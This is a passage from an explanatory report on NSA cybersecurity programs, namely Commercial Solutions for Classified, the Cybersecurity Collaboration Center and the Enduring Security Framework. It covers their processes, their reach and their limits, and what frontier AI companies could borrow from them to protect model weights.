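The document returns along the same path. An attacker who takes over the outer gateway gets data that the inner layer still protects. The attacker may also set off an alarm, since the NSA has a companion document on collecting and analyzing network data to catch intruders.

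The laptop is a weaker point because both tunnels end there. Malware that controls the laptop can read a document before encryption or after decryption, however good the tunnels are. The NSA addressed some of this risk in version 2.7, which lets customers build a device from a combination of evaluated products. The agency also introduced devices that use separate hardware to keep functions apart, and invited customers and vendors to help shape future requirements for them.

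Version 2.8.0 added quantum-resistant algorithms as objective requirements. Customers using a capability package must meet its threshold requirements. An objective requirement is a better option that may become the threshold in a later version, so vendors can see what the NSA is likely to require next and start work before they lose sales.

### From a product requirement to an approved system

The vendor, a laboratory and the NSA each have work to do before an agency can use a product in this design. The process begins with a protection profile, a set of security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as mobile phones or VPN gateways. The NSA develops these profiles with specialists from industry, government and universities. A product must meet its profile exactly. For some technologies, CSfC also requires parts of the profile that are otherwise optional, so a product can pass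 the government's general evaluation and still not qualify for CSfC.

An independent laboratory then tests the product under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, reviews the laboratory's results and issues a certificate if the product passes. NIAP can also accept evaluations from other countries in the Common Criteria agreement if they use NIAP-approved profiles.

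The vendor then signs an agreement with the NSA. The terms, set out in the agency's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, require NIAP certification of the product, separate certification of its encryption under federal standards, and a promise from the vendor to fix vulnerabilities promptly. That promise is valuable because an evaluation covers the product only as it was when tested.

The NSA then adds the product to the CSfC components list, which it updates every two or three weeks. When it withdraws approval, it moves the product to an archived list. Agencies that already have an archived product must replace it when they renew or change their system, or sooner if the security risk requires it.

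A capability package names no vendors, so an agency chooses from this list to fill the package's roles. Besides Mobile Access, there are packages for wireless networks inside government sites, connections between sites, and stored data. In 2024 the NSA added one for portable networks on the battlefield.

Many agencies lack the staff to assemble all this, so the NSA strongly encourages them to hire a trusted integrator, a company it has vetted to design, build and test these systems. At least one member of the integrator's team needs a clearance as high as the data's classification. Staff who test the system or respond to break-ins also need clearances that let them read about its weaknesses. An integrator that needs to receive classified risk assessments must have access to a secure facility, though it doesn't have to own one.

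The agency must then register its system with the NSA by submitting a checklist that shows how it meets each requirement, along with network diagrams and test results. If it wants to depart from the package, an NSA review board and a technical council consider the request before a senior official decides. Registration usually lasts a year, and the agency renews it against the latest version of the package, so it may have to change a finished system a year later.

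The agency's authorizing official, who has the power to accept the risk of running a system, signs the registration form. The NSA's Deputy National Manager for national security systems accepts the risk that remains in the published design, and the authorizing official is responsible for making sure the agency's system follows that design. The agency can therefore point to the NSA's approval if an attacker gets in through a weakness in the design, but not if a technician configured the outer gateway badly.

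### How government buying changes ordinary products

Under a government-wide policy, only products on the components list may protect classified data in a CSfC system. A vendor that ignores the profile gives up those sales, so the NSA doesn't need to order a phone maker to improve its phones. The possible market is large. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) notes that the Defense Department has well over a million employees who need secure communications, and that most systems run by the department or the intelligence agencies count as national security systems. The NSA has authority over encryption across that whole market, though CSfC competes for only part of it.

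The change log of *Mobile Device Fundamentals*, the protection profile for phones and tablets, shows how the requirements grow. A revision before April 2017 moved several features from objective to mandatory. Phones had to keep and protect security logs, and guard sensitive data while the screen was locked. They had to reject a new Bluetooth connection that used the address of a device already connected. They also had to disable JTAG, a hardware testing port that someone holding the phone might use to access its memory.

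The same revision introduced further objective requirements, including one on Bluetooth encryption, and added support for employees who use their own phones at work. Because maintaining a separate government version of a phone is expensive, a phone maker will often put these features in the model it sells to everyone. A bank or hospital that buys this phone gets protections that the NSA helped specify, even if its staff have never heard of CSfC.

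The log is not proof that NSA demand was the reason any particular phone gained a feature. Phone makers have their own reasons to resist thieves and reassure business customers. They also influence the profile. Version 3.1, from April 2017, extended the profile's biometric rules from fingerprints to faces, irises, voices and veins, probably to catch up with what phone makers wanted to sell.

Encryption algorithms spread through a similar process. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026) describes guidance written for vendors and the wider internet community as well as for government users. The first list of approved commercial algorithms, Suite B, set a baseline for protecting classified data. The next, CNSA 1.0, was an interim step toward quantum-resistant encryption, which CNSA 2.0 is meant to provide in full. A vendor that adds the new algorithms to its network equipment to keep government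 customers can also offer those algorithms to private customers.

Vendors can influence these requirements before they have to meet them. The NSA publishes draft packages with a comment form and a deadline. Traditionally, it has given these drafts version numbers ending in .8, and agencies cannot register systems based on them. The industry specialists who help write protection profiles also hear the agency's engineers' concerns directly. Most of this knowledge goes to companies that already sell security products and can spare an engineer for months of meetings.

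Open-source software can take part too, but each component needs a sponsor who accepts responsibility for it, a plan for getting it through evaluation, and a plan for updates and patches. SELinux depended on Red Hat for similar work.

### Size, speed and cost

The available figures on the program's size are old and vague. NSA's 2016 fact sheet *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)* reported hundreds of approved components, dozens of trusted integrators and a fourfold increase in registered government customers since 2015, but didn't give the number of customers.

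The same fact sheet gives the example of US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, which expected to save $2.6 million over a five-year plan and to turn in or reuse $1 million worth of Type 1 devices. It particularly valued being able to set up networks with partner countries more easily. The figures are a satisfied customer's forecasts in a brochure promoting the program, so they are weak evidence of typical savings.

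People have long complained that Common Criteria evaluations are slow. A phone or router may be near the end of its market life by the time it is certified, so agencies have to choose between an approved old product and a better new one. NIAP has tried to address this by limiting evaluations to 180 days, and the NSA says some take less than 90. The time depends on how complex the product is, how much evidence the vendor still has to produce, and whether the laboratory has staff available. Evaluations in other countries may take longer.

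Outside the 180-day limit, a vendor also needs time to build the required features, prepare for the laboratory's evaluation, get the separate encryption certification and conclude an agreement with the NSA. The agency and NIAP charge nothing for overseeing an evaluation, but the vendor pays the laboratory and its own engineers. A large network equipment company can bear these costs more easily than a startup with one product and no certainty of a government sale.

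Getting approved as an integrator takes about a month from application to signed agreement. The NSA says customers can field a complete CSfC system in months rather than years. Its own designs sometimes change much more slowly. The agency reviews its design packages twice a year, but in mid-2025 the approved package for stored data was still the November 2020 version.

### What an AI company can copy

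A frontier AI company can download the packages and build what they describe without asking permission. It could move model weights between data centers through two nested tunnels, using products from different vendors and separate certificate authorities. This is the "Rule of Two" that Thiergart and colleagues adopted in their draft standard for AI companies. The company could also encrypt stored copies of its weights twice and use the NSA's registration checklist for its own audits. The components list would save it some work because independent laboratories have already tested the listed products.

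A company that copies a design from the program can't register the resulting system, because registration is for government systems. The NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012) warns on its cover that anyone using the design outside government systems does so "at the data owner's own risk." No NSA engineer reviews the company's network diagrams, and no official accepts the remaining risk. The company also has no right to receive NSA warnings about risks in the program's products or advice on how to reduce them.

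An AI company could enter the program by supplying a model that an agency runs on a classified network. The agency could register the connections to that system, and the company's cleared staff might learn a lot from working on it. But the registration would not cover the commercial data centers where the company trains its models and keeps most copies of the weights.

Every public capability package also has a classified assessment of the risks that remain after a customer builds what the package describes. Government customers can get the assessment through two classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, or request a copy from the NSA, and cleared integrators can read it when their work requires it. The NSA has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it could help attackers. But an AI company that has only the public package can't tell which of the remaining weaknesses matter most for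 its own systems.

An AI company that copied the stored-data package perfectly would still leave its model weights exposed for most of the time they are in use. The package protects a device only when it is switched off or before a user has signed in through both layers. That works well for a lost laptop, but an AI company's servers run day and night with the weights loaded, so an intruder would usually find them already unlocked. The package also protects the data's secrecy but not its integrity, so it doesn't stop someone who gets hold of a device from altering it. A company worried about sabotage of its models would need other defenses.

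The tunnels have a similar limit. They protect weights traveling between data centers, but the weights come out of the inner tunnel unencrypted, so an intruder on that internal network, or an employee with legitimate access, doesn't need to break any encryption to steal them. The thief might even send the weights out through the company's own tunnels, which would hide them from anyone watching the line.

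The most serious gap is that the NSA's packages for mobile access, wireless networks, connections between sites and stored data don't protect model weights while AI chips are using them. A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can do ordinary calculations on them. RAND recommended in 2024 that companies use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrators can't read.

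The NSA could write a protection profile for AI chips and wait for manufacturers to meet it, as it did with phones. But it would have less influence, because AI and cloud companies buy far more of these chips than the government does. Chip makers would probably pay more attention if those companies asked for the same protections.

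## How the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center passes intelligence to companies

The NSA opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to share what it knows about foreign hackers with companies and to learn what those companies are seeing. This complements new code and product requirements, which can take years to reach a company's network and don't identify who is currently attacking it. The center gives military contractors free security services, exchanges findings with large technology and security firms, and works on public advisories. It also houses the NSA's office for AI security.

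### An office outside the fence

The NSA put the center in an open business park outside its fence, according to an anniversary text republished by CSIAC, a Defense Department information service. Morgan Adamski, the center's first chief, told Federal News Network that the agency needed to deal directly with companies, share information quickly and have a place they could visit.

Before that, the NSA usually passed its findings to industry through other agencies. Adamski told AFCEA, a military communications association, that direct contact had helped the NSA work out faster who was behind incidents, because its analysts could compare their own information with what companies knew. At an event covered by MeriTalk, she said that in older partnerships the government often sent out information without context, and companies sent theirs into "a black hole."

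The center can't have that kind of conversation with every contractor. The defense industrial base has more than 300,000 companies according to Adamski, and more than 100,000 according to the NSA's review of fiscal year 2024. The center therefore works closely with the largest security companies, whose products protect many others, and offers smaller contractors services that need little staff time on either side.

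### How protective DNS works

An engineer at a small parts supplier clicks a link in a forged invoice that arrived by email. Before the browser can load the page, the computer has to convert the name in the link into a server's numeric address. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, by sending the name to a server called a resolver. An ordinary resolver returns the address without checking whether the website belongs to a criminal.

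If the supplier has enrolled in the NSA's protective DNS service, the request goes to a filtering resolver that a commercial provider helped set up. The resolver checks the name against lists of known malicious domains before it answers. The NSA adds entries based on its signals intelligence, its own analysis and information from partners. If the name is on a list, the resolver blocks the request, so the engineer's computer never contacts the attacker's server.

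Analysts receive a record of the refused request. One refusal may only mean that somebody clicked a bad link. But if the same computer requests a listed domain every few minutes through the night, it probably already has malware trying to reach its controllers. Requests for that domain from several contractors suggest a wider campaign.

This is a convenient way to use secret intelligence, because the contractor doesn't need to know how the NSA found the domain. Officials also have less secret information to remove before sharing a domain name than before sharing a report on the hackers who use it. The NSA still takes some risk, since hackers whose domains stop working may guess that someone has discovered them.

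The filter can't block a domain that nobody has identified as malicious yet. It also misses malware that already has a server's numeric address, because that malware doesn't need to look up a domain. Nor does the filter stop an intruder who signs in with a stolen password.

### Scanning, testing and private warnings

The center's second service, attack surface management, looks for weaknesses in the equipment that a contractor has connected to the internet. The NSA examines this equipment as an attacker would and sends the company a prioritized list of problems. Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work with defense contractors, said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers still preferred to break in through publicly known flaws that companies had not fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA: 1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) covers a talk in which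 she explained that the hackers don't need to use a rare and expensive secret flaw on such companies.

In fiscal year 2024 the center extended its support to more than 50 transport companies working for the US military. It found that several were running software with known flaws that hackers were trying to exploit. The NSA says the companies responded to its warnings within hours, installed the fixes and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

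The center shares threat intelligence with a contractor's analysts over a secure channel. They receive unpublished reports written for defense companies and can send back questions. Although the channel is private, Bickley described its material to MeriTalk as unclassified. The channel is most useful to companies with analysts to read the reports, which many small contractors don't have.

The NSA added automated penetration testing in 2024. Contractors run software from Horizon3.ai that attacks their internal networks, starting from outside or with the access a malicious employee would have. After a contractor fixes a problem, the software repeats the attack to check the repair. At one research company with several military contracts, the test took five minutes to reach a store of more than three million files, some of which contained very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines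 and aircraft carriers.

A contractor can take one service or all four. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* says that the services are free because the Defense Department pays, and that enrollment can take less than 30 minutes. Nondisclosure agreements cover the partnerships. Contractors don't have to report incidents to the center, though they must still follow any reporting rules in their military contracts.

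### What companies and the NSA learn from each other

A company can see what is happening on its own network, but it may not know who is responsible or what they want. The NSA may know a foreign hacking group's plans without knowing which American companies it has breached.

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked the network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, and Viasat gave the NSA technical evidence that same day. Adamski said in AFCEA's *On Point* that this evidence helped the agency understand the threat, and that the White House publicly blamed Russia not long afterward.

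In another case, several companies sent the center tips about suspicious activity, which helped the NSA discover hackers scanning defense contractors for a known flaw. The center warned those contractors before anyone could detect a break-in. Further work with the companies revealed more of the servers and methods that hackers backed by China were using.

The best known campaign was carried out by Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who entered the networks of American critical infrastructure such as utilities. The NSA and companies identified the group's activity in 2023. The hackers used real employees' accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, a method called living off the land. This left little or no malware for security software to find.

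A company's records might show an administrator's account running an unusual command at three in the morning, which could be routine maintenance. If the NSA tells the company that Chinese hackers are using the same command to prepare for sabotage, the company has a reason to investigate. The company's records, in turn, show the NSA how the hackers behave once they are inside a network.

Public accounts don't specify which discoveries came from companies and which from intelligence. Kristina Walter, who succeeded Adamski, said that the NSA, the FBI and the private sector had found the hackers together and worked out how they used legitimate accounts to keep their access. The NSA and its partners published the group's methods in May 2023. In 2024 they released more about its targets and behavior, along with a guide to detecting living off the land. The center also shared information with individual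 companies. In fiscal year 2024 it helped a partner discover that Volt Typhoon was targeting an American cybersecurity company that supplied software to the military.

In July 2025 Walter said the Volt Typhoon hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time and "were not successful in that campaign." But TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* also mentions reports that the group had gained access to control systems at an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Walter was judging her own agency's work, and her assessment could not account for intruders who are still undiscovered.

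Large technology companies can spread a finding much further than the NSA could alone. If the agency tells a security company how to recognize an attack, that company can update its products for all its customers. The NSA says its work with such companies has improved protection on billions of devices. The agency also tells software makers about some previously unknown flaws that Chinese hackers are exploiting, so the makers can fix them for everyone.

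Public advisories reach companies that have no relationship with the NSA. The agency published 43 cybersecurity reports in fiscal year 2024, most of them with other American agencies or foreign allies. Adamski said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, has a "broad megaphone" for getting this guidance to companies. The FBI's field offices often already know the companies involved. But the hackers described in an advisory can also read it and change their methods.

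### What the numbers measure

The center grew quickly, from 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to the news site ExecutiveGov, although officials later said it had started with one. In March 2024, Adamski said it had more than 1,000, in remarks covered by MeriTalk. Enrollment in the free services is counted separately, though it overlaps with the partner counts. More than 600 organizations had enrolled by the end of 2023, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains*. The service totals for November 2024 come from NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024).

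| Date | Reported figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first year | More than 100 partners | Reach | ExecutiveGov |
| 2023 | More than 600 organizations using the free services | Reach | SoS-VO |
| Fiscal year 2024 | More than 1,300 partners, 1,000 of them or other companies enrolled in the free services | Reach | NSA |
| Fiscal year 2024 | About 35,000 exchanges between analysts | Activity | NSA |
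| November 2024 | 4 billion blocks by protective DNS | Activity | NSA |
| November 2024 | More than 30,000 serious flaws found | Possible harm | NSA |
| August 2025 | 50,000 flaws found at 200 contractors, more than 70 percent of them fixed | Risk removed | Infosecurity Magazine |

The 1,000 enrolled companies were at most 1 percent of the defense industrial base, or about a third of 1 percent if there are 300,000 contractors. In August 2025, Horizon3.ai's chief executive described a plan to expand the testing program from 200 contractors to 1,000 that year.

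The large number of blocks is a poor measure of harm prevented, because one infected computer can request the same domain thousands of times a day and the total includes domains that are only suspicious. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The NSA's annual review for 2023 reported 10 billion blocked connections, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains*, while the contractor services' total in November 2024 was 4 billion. The two figures may cover different groups of users.

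Just over 140 million of those 4 billion blocks, about 3.5 percent, came from indicators that the NSA had supplied. The rest relied on other information, much of which a company could probably buy. For a group of more than 20 suppliers to the US military's European Command, however, NSA indicators accounted for 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocked threats, or about 94 percent. The NSA's indicators may be more useful to companies that foreign states are actively targeting, but one group is too little evidence to show this.

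The number of repaired flaws is better evidence of a benefit, because each repair closes a possible way in, but nobody knows how many of those flaws an attacker would have used. The transport companies' case is the closest to evidence of prevented harm, since hackers were already trying to exploit the flaws when the companies fixed them. A stronger test would compare break-ins at enrolled contractors with break-ins at similar companies that hadn't enrolled, but none of these figures provides that comparison.

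### Who qualifies

The free services are open to companies that have a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. On the NSA's enrollment form, companies enter the contract number and the codes that identify them as government contractors.

An AI company can meet this test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on Bickley's talk, the center's small contractors include AI companies whose models the Defense Department is adopting. An AI company with a modest subcontract could therefore get intelligence that a more important competitor without one can't.

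The NSA designed the services to protect sensitive military information on contractors' networks, mainly those of small businesses with few security staff. A frontier AI company can already scan its own equipment and hire people to test its defenses, so it would gain more from the NSA's unpublished indicators and direct contact with analysts who follow the groups likely to attack it.

A company without a contract or the required information can't enroll, however valuable its technology is to a foreign state. It can still read the public advisories, and its security suppliers may be using information from the NSA. It can also buy a commercial DNS filter, but the filter won't have the indicators that the NSA shares only through its own service. CISA has a similar service, but its *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024) says the service is for federal agencies.

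The center requires a military contract for its free services, but it also has less formal partnerships. The NSA describes these partnerships as a way to defend the nation's most sensitive networks and doesn't list a military contract as a condition. An AI company without one could therefore exchange information with the center if the agency wanted to work with it, but the company can't sign up by filling in a form.

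### The 2015 information-sharing law

An AI company that finds an intruder looking for its model weights may want to warn a competitor, but its lawyers may worry that the warning will reveal customers' data, lead to a lawsuit, or make regulators object to competitors working together. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share signs of an attack, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, or ways to defend against it.

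The law shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing this information in good faith, but not over the defensive measures they operate. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public records requests. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), a company doesn't lose legal privilege over material by sharing it under the law, and the law limits the government's use of that material for regulatory enforcement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law doesn't oblige anyone to share information or act on what they receive.

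To get this protection, companies must act for a cybersecurity purpose, make reasonable efforts to remove personal information that isn't needed to describe the threat, and share through authorized channels. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears* (2025) gives the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and established industry sharing groups as examples of these channels. A company that sends information straight to the NSA may not have the same protection from lawsuits. The center's nondisclosure agreements keep information confidential, but they can't stop a third party from suing.

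The law also requires federal agencies to share threat information with companies promptly, including classified information with people who have the right clearances. According to Lawfare, this makes sharing the government's default. But companies have complained about how little they get back. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, reported that sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had fallen to an all-time low. The reasons it listed included limited sharing by the government in return, legal worries, narrow rules on what companies could share, and too much low-value information.

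As of early December 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November, until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). After another short lapse, Congress renewed it on February 3 through September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). A temporary funding bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

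A longer renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked one because he wants to add limits on government pressure over online speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the law for 10 years, but the Senate version would not.

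The repeated deadlines seem to have discouraged new participants more than existing ones. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have kept some organizations from starting or expanding it. Daniel believes the law's existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks.

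## How the Enduring Security Framework works with company executives and engineers

The Enduring Security Framework (ESF) is a working group of officials, company executives and engineers. At its best, it has persuaded manufacturers to change their products, whereas the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center mainly warns companies about active hackers. The clearest case began in 2010, when officials secretly told a group of chief executives that an attacker could permanently disable their companies' computers.

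### Three levels

In October 2008, the government assigned the NSA to set up the ESF with the Department of Homeland Security. Members of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies had grown increasingly concerned, and the deputy secretary of defense had been holding informal meetings with industry. An anniversary booklet published by CISA gives this history and describes the ESF's three levels.

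The Executive Steering Group sets the broad aims. Its leaders are the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, the director of national intelligence, and the chief executives of member companies. In the Operations Group, the directors of the NSA and CISA work with companies' chief technology officers to turn those aims into projects with defined results. Working panels of engineers and other specialists then each study one problem and recommend solutions. The NSA runs the secretariat, according to NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)*.

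The emails of Schmidt and Alexander (2013), released by the NSA, show how the Enduring Security Framework used both engineers, who can judge whether a fix will work, and chief executives, who can commit money that engineers can't. In June 2012 Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, invited Google's Eric Schmidt to a meeting on the security of mobile devices. Engineers, mainly from Google, Apple and Microsoft, had recently agreed on a set of security principles. Alexander explained that when a project reached this point, the NSA would give the chief executives of key companies a classified briefing on the threat and ask them to commit to the solution. The four-hour meeting would be held in a secure facility near San Jose's airport. Schmidt replied that he was unlikely to be in California that week.

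Engineers' requirements only need to state what a product must do, such as reject an update that lacks a valid signature, so they don't have to reveal classified information from the briefings. A company can give such requirements to staff and suppliers who have no clearance, and a standards agency can publish them.

### The briefing on firmware

The BIOS, or Basic Input/Output System, is the first software that a computer's main processor runs at startup. It tests and starts the hardware, then loads the operating system. Manufacturers store it on a rewritable chip so they can fix bugs later. An attacker who can rewrite the chip can hide malware there that will survive even if the owner reinstalls the operating system. The attacker can also fill the chip with junk data. The computer then won't start, so the owner can't run a repair program on it.

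KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012), a report by NPR's Tom Gjelten, describes a spring 2010 session in which officials told executives from companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard (HP), "We can turn your computer into a brick." The ESF held such sessions two or three times a year and gave the executives one-day Top Secret clearances. Officials also discussed some of the NSA's and US military's own cyberweapons. Alexander later hinted at the reason in Senate testimony, saying that if Americans could build such tools, other smart people could too.

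Several of Gjelten's sources said the warning came from research into a design flaw. The manufacturers already knew about the flaw but hadn't realized that someone who got into a machine could use the flaw to destroy it. The briefing gave the people who controlled the companies' budgets a reason to fix the flaw, without having to teach their engineers much.

An ESF panel worked on the problem from September 2010 to June 2011. It wrote requirements for protecting the BIOS on PCs and servers, and considered the firmware, or built-in software, on add-in cards and network devices. It also developed ways for a machine to report whether its firmware was intact. Alexander named Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft as the main companies involved. In June 2012 he said the project had taken place over the previous 18 months, so some of the work probably continued after the panel finished.

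### The connection to NIST's guidelines

In April 2011, while the panel was still working, NIST published its recommendations for desktops and laptops in *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011). Under these guidelines, the manufacturer signs each genuine BIOS update with a secret cryptographic key. If malware tries to install a destructive update, the computer checks the signature and rejects it, because the attacker doesn't have the key.

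The computer must also stop other programs from writing to the BIOS chip directly, and no component may be able to bypass the signature check. Manufacturers can make an exception for someone who is physically at the machine. The guidelines don't cover attackers who replace the chip or tamper with a computer before delivery.

The subject and timing closely match the ESF project, but neither the ESF nor the NSA appears in the acknowledgments, which are addressed to unnamed colleagues and people who commented on a draft. *Build safety into the very beginning of the computer system* (2011) describes BIOS security as a new area of focus for NIST's computer scientists.

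NIST's later guidelines provide better evidence. In *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, Regenscheid (2014) thanked four NSA employees for "substantial contributions," as well as engineers from AMD, Cisco, Dell, IBM and Intel. The guidelines had to cover the small extra processors that let administrators manage servers remotely, since some of these processors can also update the BIOS.

Regenscheid (2017), in the draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, again thanked NSA staff, including one of the same four, and engineers from companies including HP and Microsoft. The draft recommended that computers be able to detect damaged firmware and restore a good copy, which would help them recover from the kind of attack the executives had heard about. NSA staff certainly helped NIST with these later guidelines and probably influenced the 2011 ones, though the evidence for that is circumstantial.

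### What manufacturers changed

Dell responded within months, announcing in *Securing Government IT from the Ground Up* that its Precision, OptiPlex and Latitude computers met the NIST guidelines "right out of the box." It presented this as a service to government customers and claimed to be the only supplier whose full range of PCs complied.

Government purchasing then added pressure on other manufacturers. In a Department of Homeland Security memo, *Protected BIOS for New Procurements of Desktop and Laptop Computers*, Stempfley (2012) told federal agencies to include the protections, as far as possible, in their requirements for new PCs by October 2012. She acknowledged that attacks on the BIOS were still rare. Several manufacturers already included the protections in their business computers.

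These changes didn't make the BIOS safe from skilled attackers. *BIOS Hacking* (Schneier, 2015) describes researchers who bypassed the protections and installed malicious code. Many versions of the BIOS shared code, so the researchers could find similar flaws in many different machines.

### The NSA's account of a foreign plot

The NSA told a more dramatic story on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in December 2013, while the agency faced heavy criticism over Edward Snowden's leaks. Debora Plunkett, who directed the agency's cyberdefense work, told Miller (2013) in *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* that an NSA analyst had discovered a foreign state's plan to develop and use malware that would destroy computers. The malware would have been disguised as a software update. Plunkett believed the attack would have worked and said it could "literally take down the U.S. economy."

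The NSA wouldn't name the country, but CBS, citing unnamed security experts, said it was China. CBS also reported that the NSA had worked with computer manufacturers to close the vulnerability.

Some outside experts were unconvinced. In *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013), Robert Graham, who ran the security company Errata Security, complained that the NSA had given no technical details. Any malware could damage a BIOS, he wrote, and the program had shown the wrong kind of chip. He thought there was probably a real event behind the story, but perhaps a minor one. An analyst might have read idle talk on a Chinese hacking forum and advised manufacturers to check their BIOS code. InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* quoted another expert who thought that such an attack was possible but that nobody knew whether this one had happened.

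*Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up* (2017), a post on the political blog emptywheel, raised a different doubt. Two days before the broadcast, the NSA had notified Congress of classified information it had authorized for disclosure, and the readable parts of the notice didn't mention the plot. But the NSA had blacked out other parts, and the notice did refer generally to government efforts against cyber threats, so the omission proves little. The post also argued that such an attack would ruin China's own economy. That is a good reason to doubt that an attack was imminent, but a state might still develop such a weapon for use in a war.

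The design flaw, the ESF panel and the changes to computers are well documented. The evidence for a foreign plot is much weaker, because it comes from NSA officials and unnamed experts who gave no details that outsiders could check. Gjelten's 2012 report traced the warning to research and didn't describe a foreign plan. Both accounts could be true if the NSA learned of a foreign state's interest and then studied whether the attack would work. Anne Neuberger, the ESF's first chief, later described the threat as "imminent" in the CISA booklet, but the booklet was promoting the ESF.

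### Why this approach suited firmware

The five main companies supplied processors, operating systems and many of the computers that businesses bought, so a small number of executives could change a large share of new machines. Only the industry could have done this, because a computer's owner has no influence over the earliest stages of startup. NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* (2017), which covers the firmware that has replaced the traditional BIOS, explains that the firmware vendor controls those stages.

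The companies also shared one problem, could agree on the same basic solution, and could adopt it without revealing any secrets. A foreign hacker who found that new computers rejected unsigned updates couldn't tell whether the NSA had uncovered a plot or the manufacturers had decided to fix a known weakness. And since the fix was a permanent change to the product, the NSA didn't have to keep giving companies new intelligence.

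This approach is less suited to protecting AI model weights. There are only a few frontier AI companies, but thieves could try to steal the weights in many ways, and no single product change would stop them all. A component that all the companies use would be a better subject for a panel. The 2017 NIST draft already covers firmware on graphics processors, which run many AI models. As with the BIOS, a few manufacturers could change that firmware for many customers.

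### From product changes to public guidance

After the BIOS project, ESF panels worked on mobile devices, destructive malware, outsourced network services and the accurate timekeeping that computer networks need. The ESF first put its name on a public product in May 2021, when it released a paper on threats to 5G mobile networks. It then produced a four-part series on the cloud systems behind these networks. The series covered how to detect intruders moving through a network and how to protect the integrity of the underlying systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, NSA ESF Team Releases 5G Cybersecurity Guidance Part Focused on Integrity*.

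In 2022 the ESF began publishing guidance on the software supply chain, the many companies and open-source projects whose code ends up in a finished program. This guidance contributed to NIST's work on secure software development. In 2023 the ESF published advice on managing open-source code and software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, customers can use these lists to check whether their software is affected. The ESF also wrote about sign-on technology that year, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

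Guidance requires much more work from the people it is meant to protect than built-in protection does. The buyer of a Dell laptop in 2011 got the new BIOS protection without needing to know about it. But in its 2017 firmware guidance, the NSA asks administrators to set passwords, install updates, turn off unneeded startup devices and enable Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of software that runs during startup. An organization that doesn't have time for this work gets little benefit from the guidance.

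The later subjects also involved far more companies. Thousands of firms write software, so a few chief executives couldn't fix the supply chain by agreeing to one design change. The ESF could still influence products indirectly if large customers turned its advice into purchasing requirements. For firmware, the NSA's *Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* similarly advises organizations to require manufacturers to enable Secure Boot, and cites NIST's BIOS guidelines in support.

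The last known public ESF document is a 22-page report on technical standards from July 2024. It recommends hosting more standards conferences in the United States and training more specialists (ExecutiveGov, 2024). This is useful policy advice, but it is much less concrete than a change to the firmware in every new business computer.

### Member companies

The chart in CISA's booklet shows 13 industry members in 2010, 17 in 2014, 18 in 2018, 28 in 2021 and 34 in 2023. The early members came from the defense and information technology industries, and communications companies joined in 2021. Alexander's email, however, mentions 18 chief executives at the launch. Perhaps some of their companies didn't become regular members.

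At least two companies that now build advanced AI models have taken part in the ESF. Microsoft worked on the BIOS and mobile projects. Google co-founder Sergey Brin attended ESF sessions, and Alexander thanked three other Google staff for their contributions in 2011. But this work was about computers and phones, and it doesn't show that either company is still a member. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has ever belonged to the ESF.

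### The advisory council and its termination

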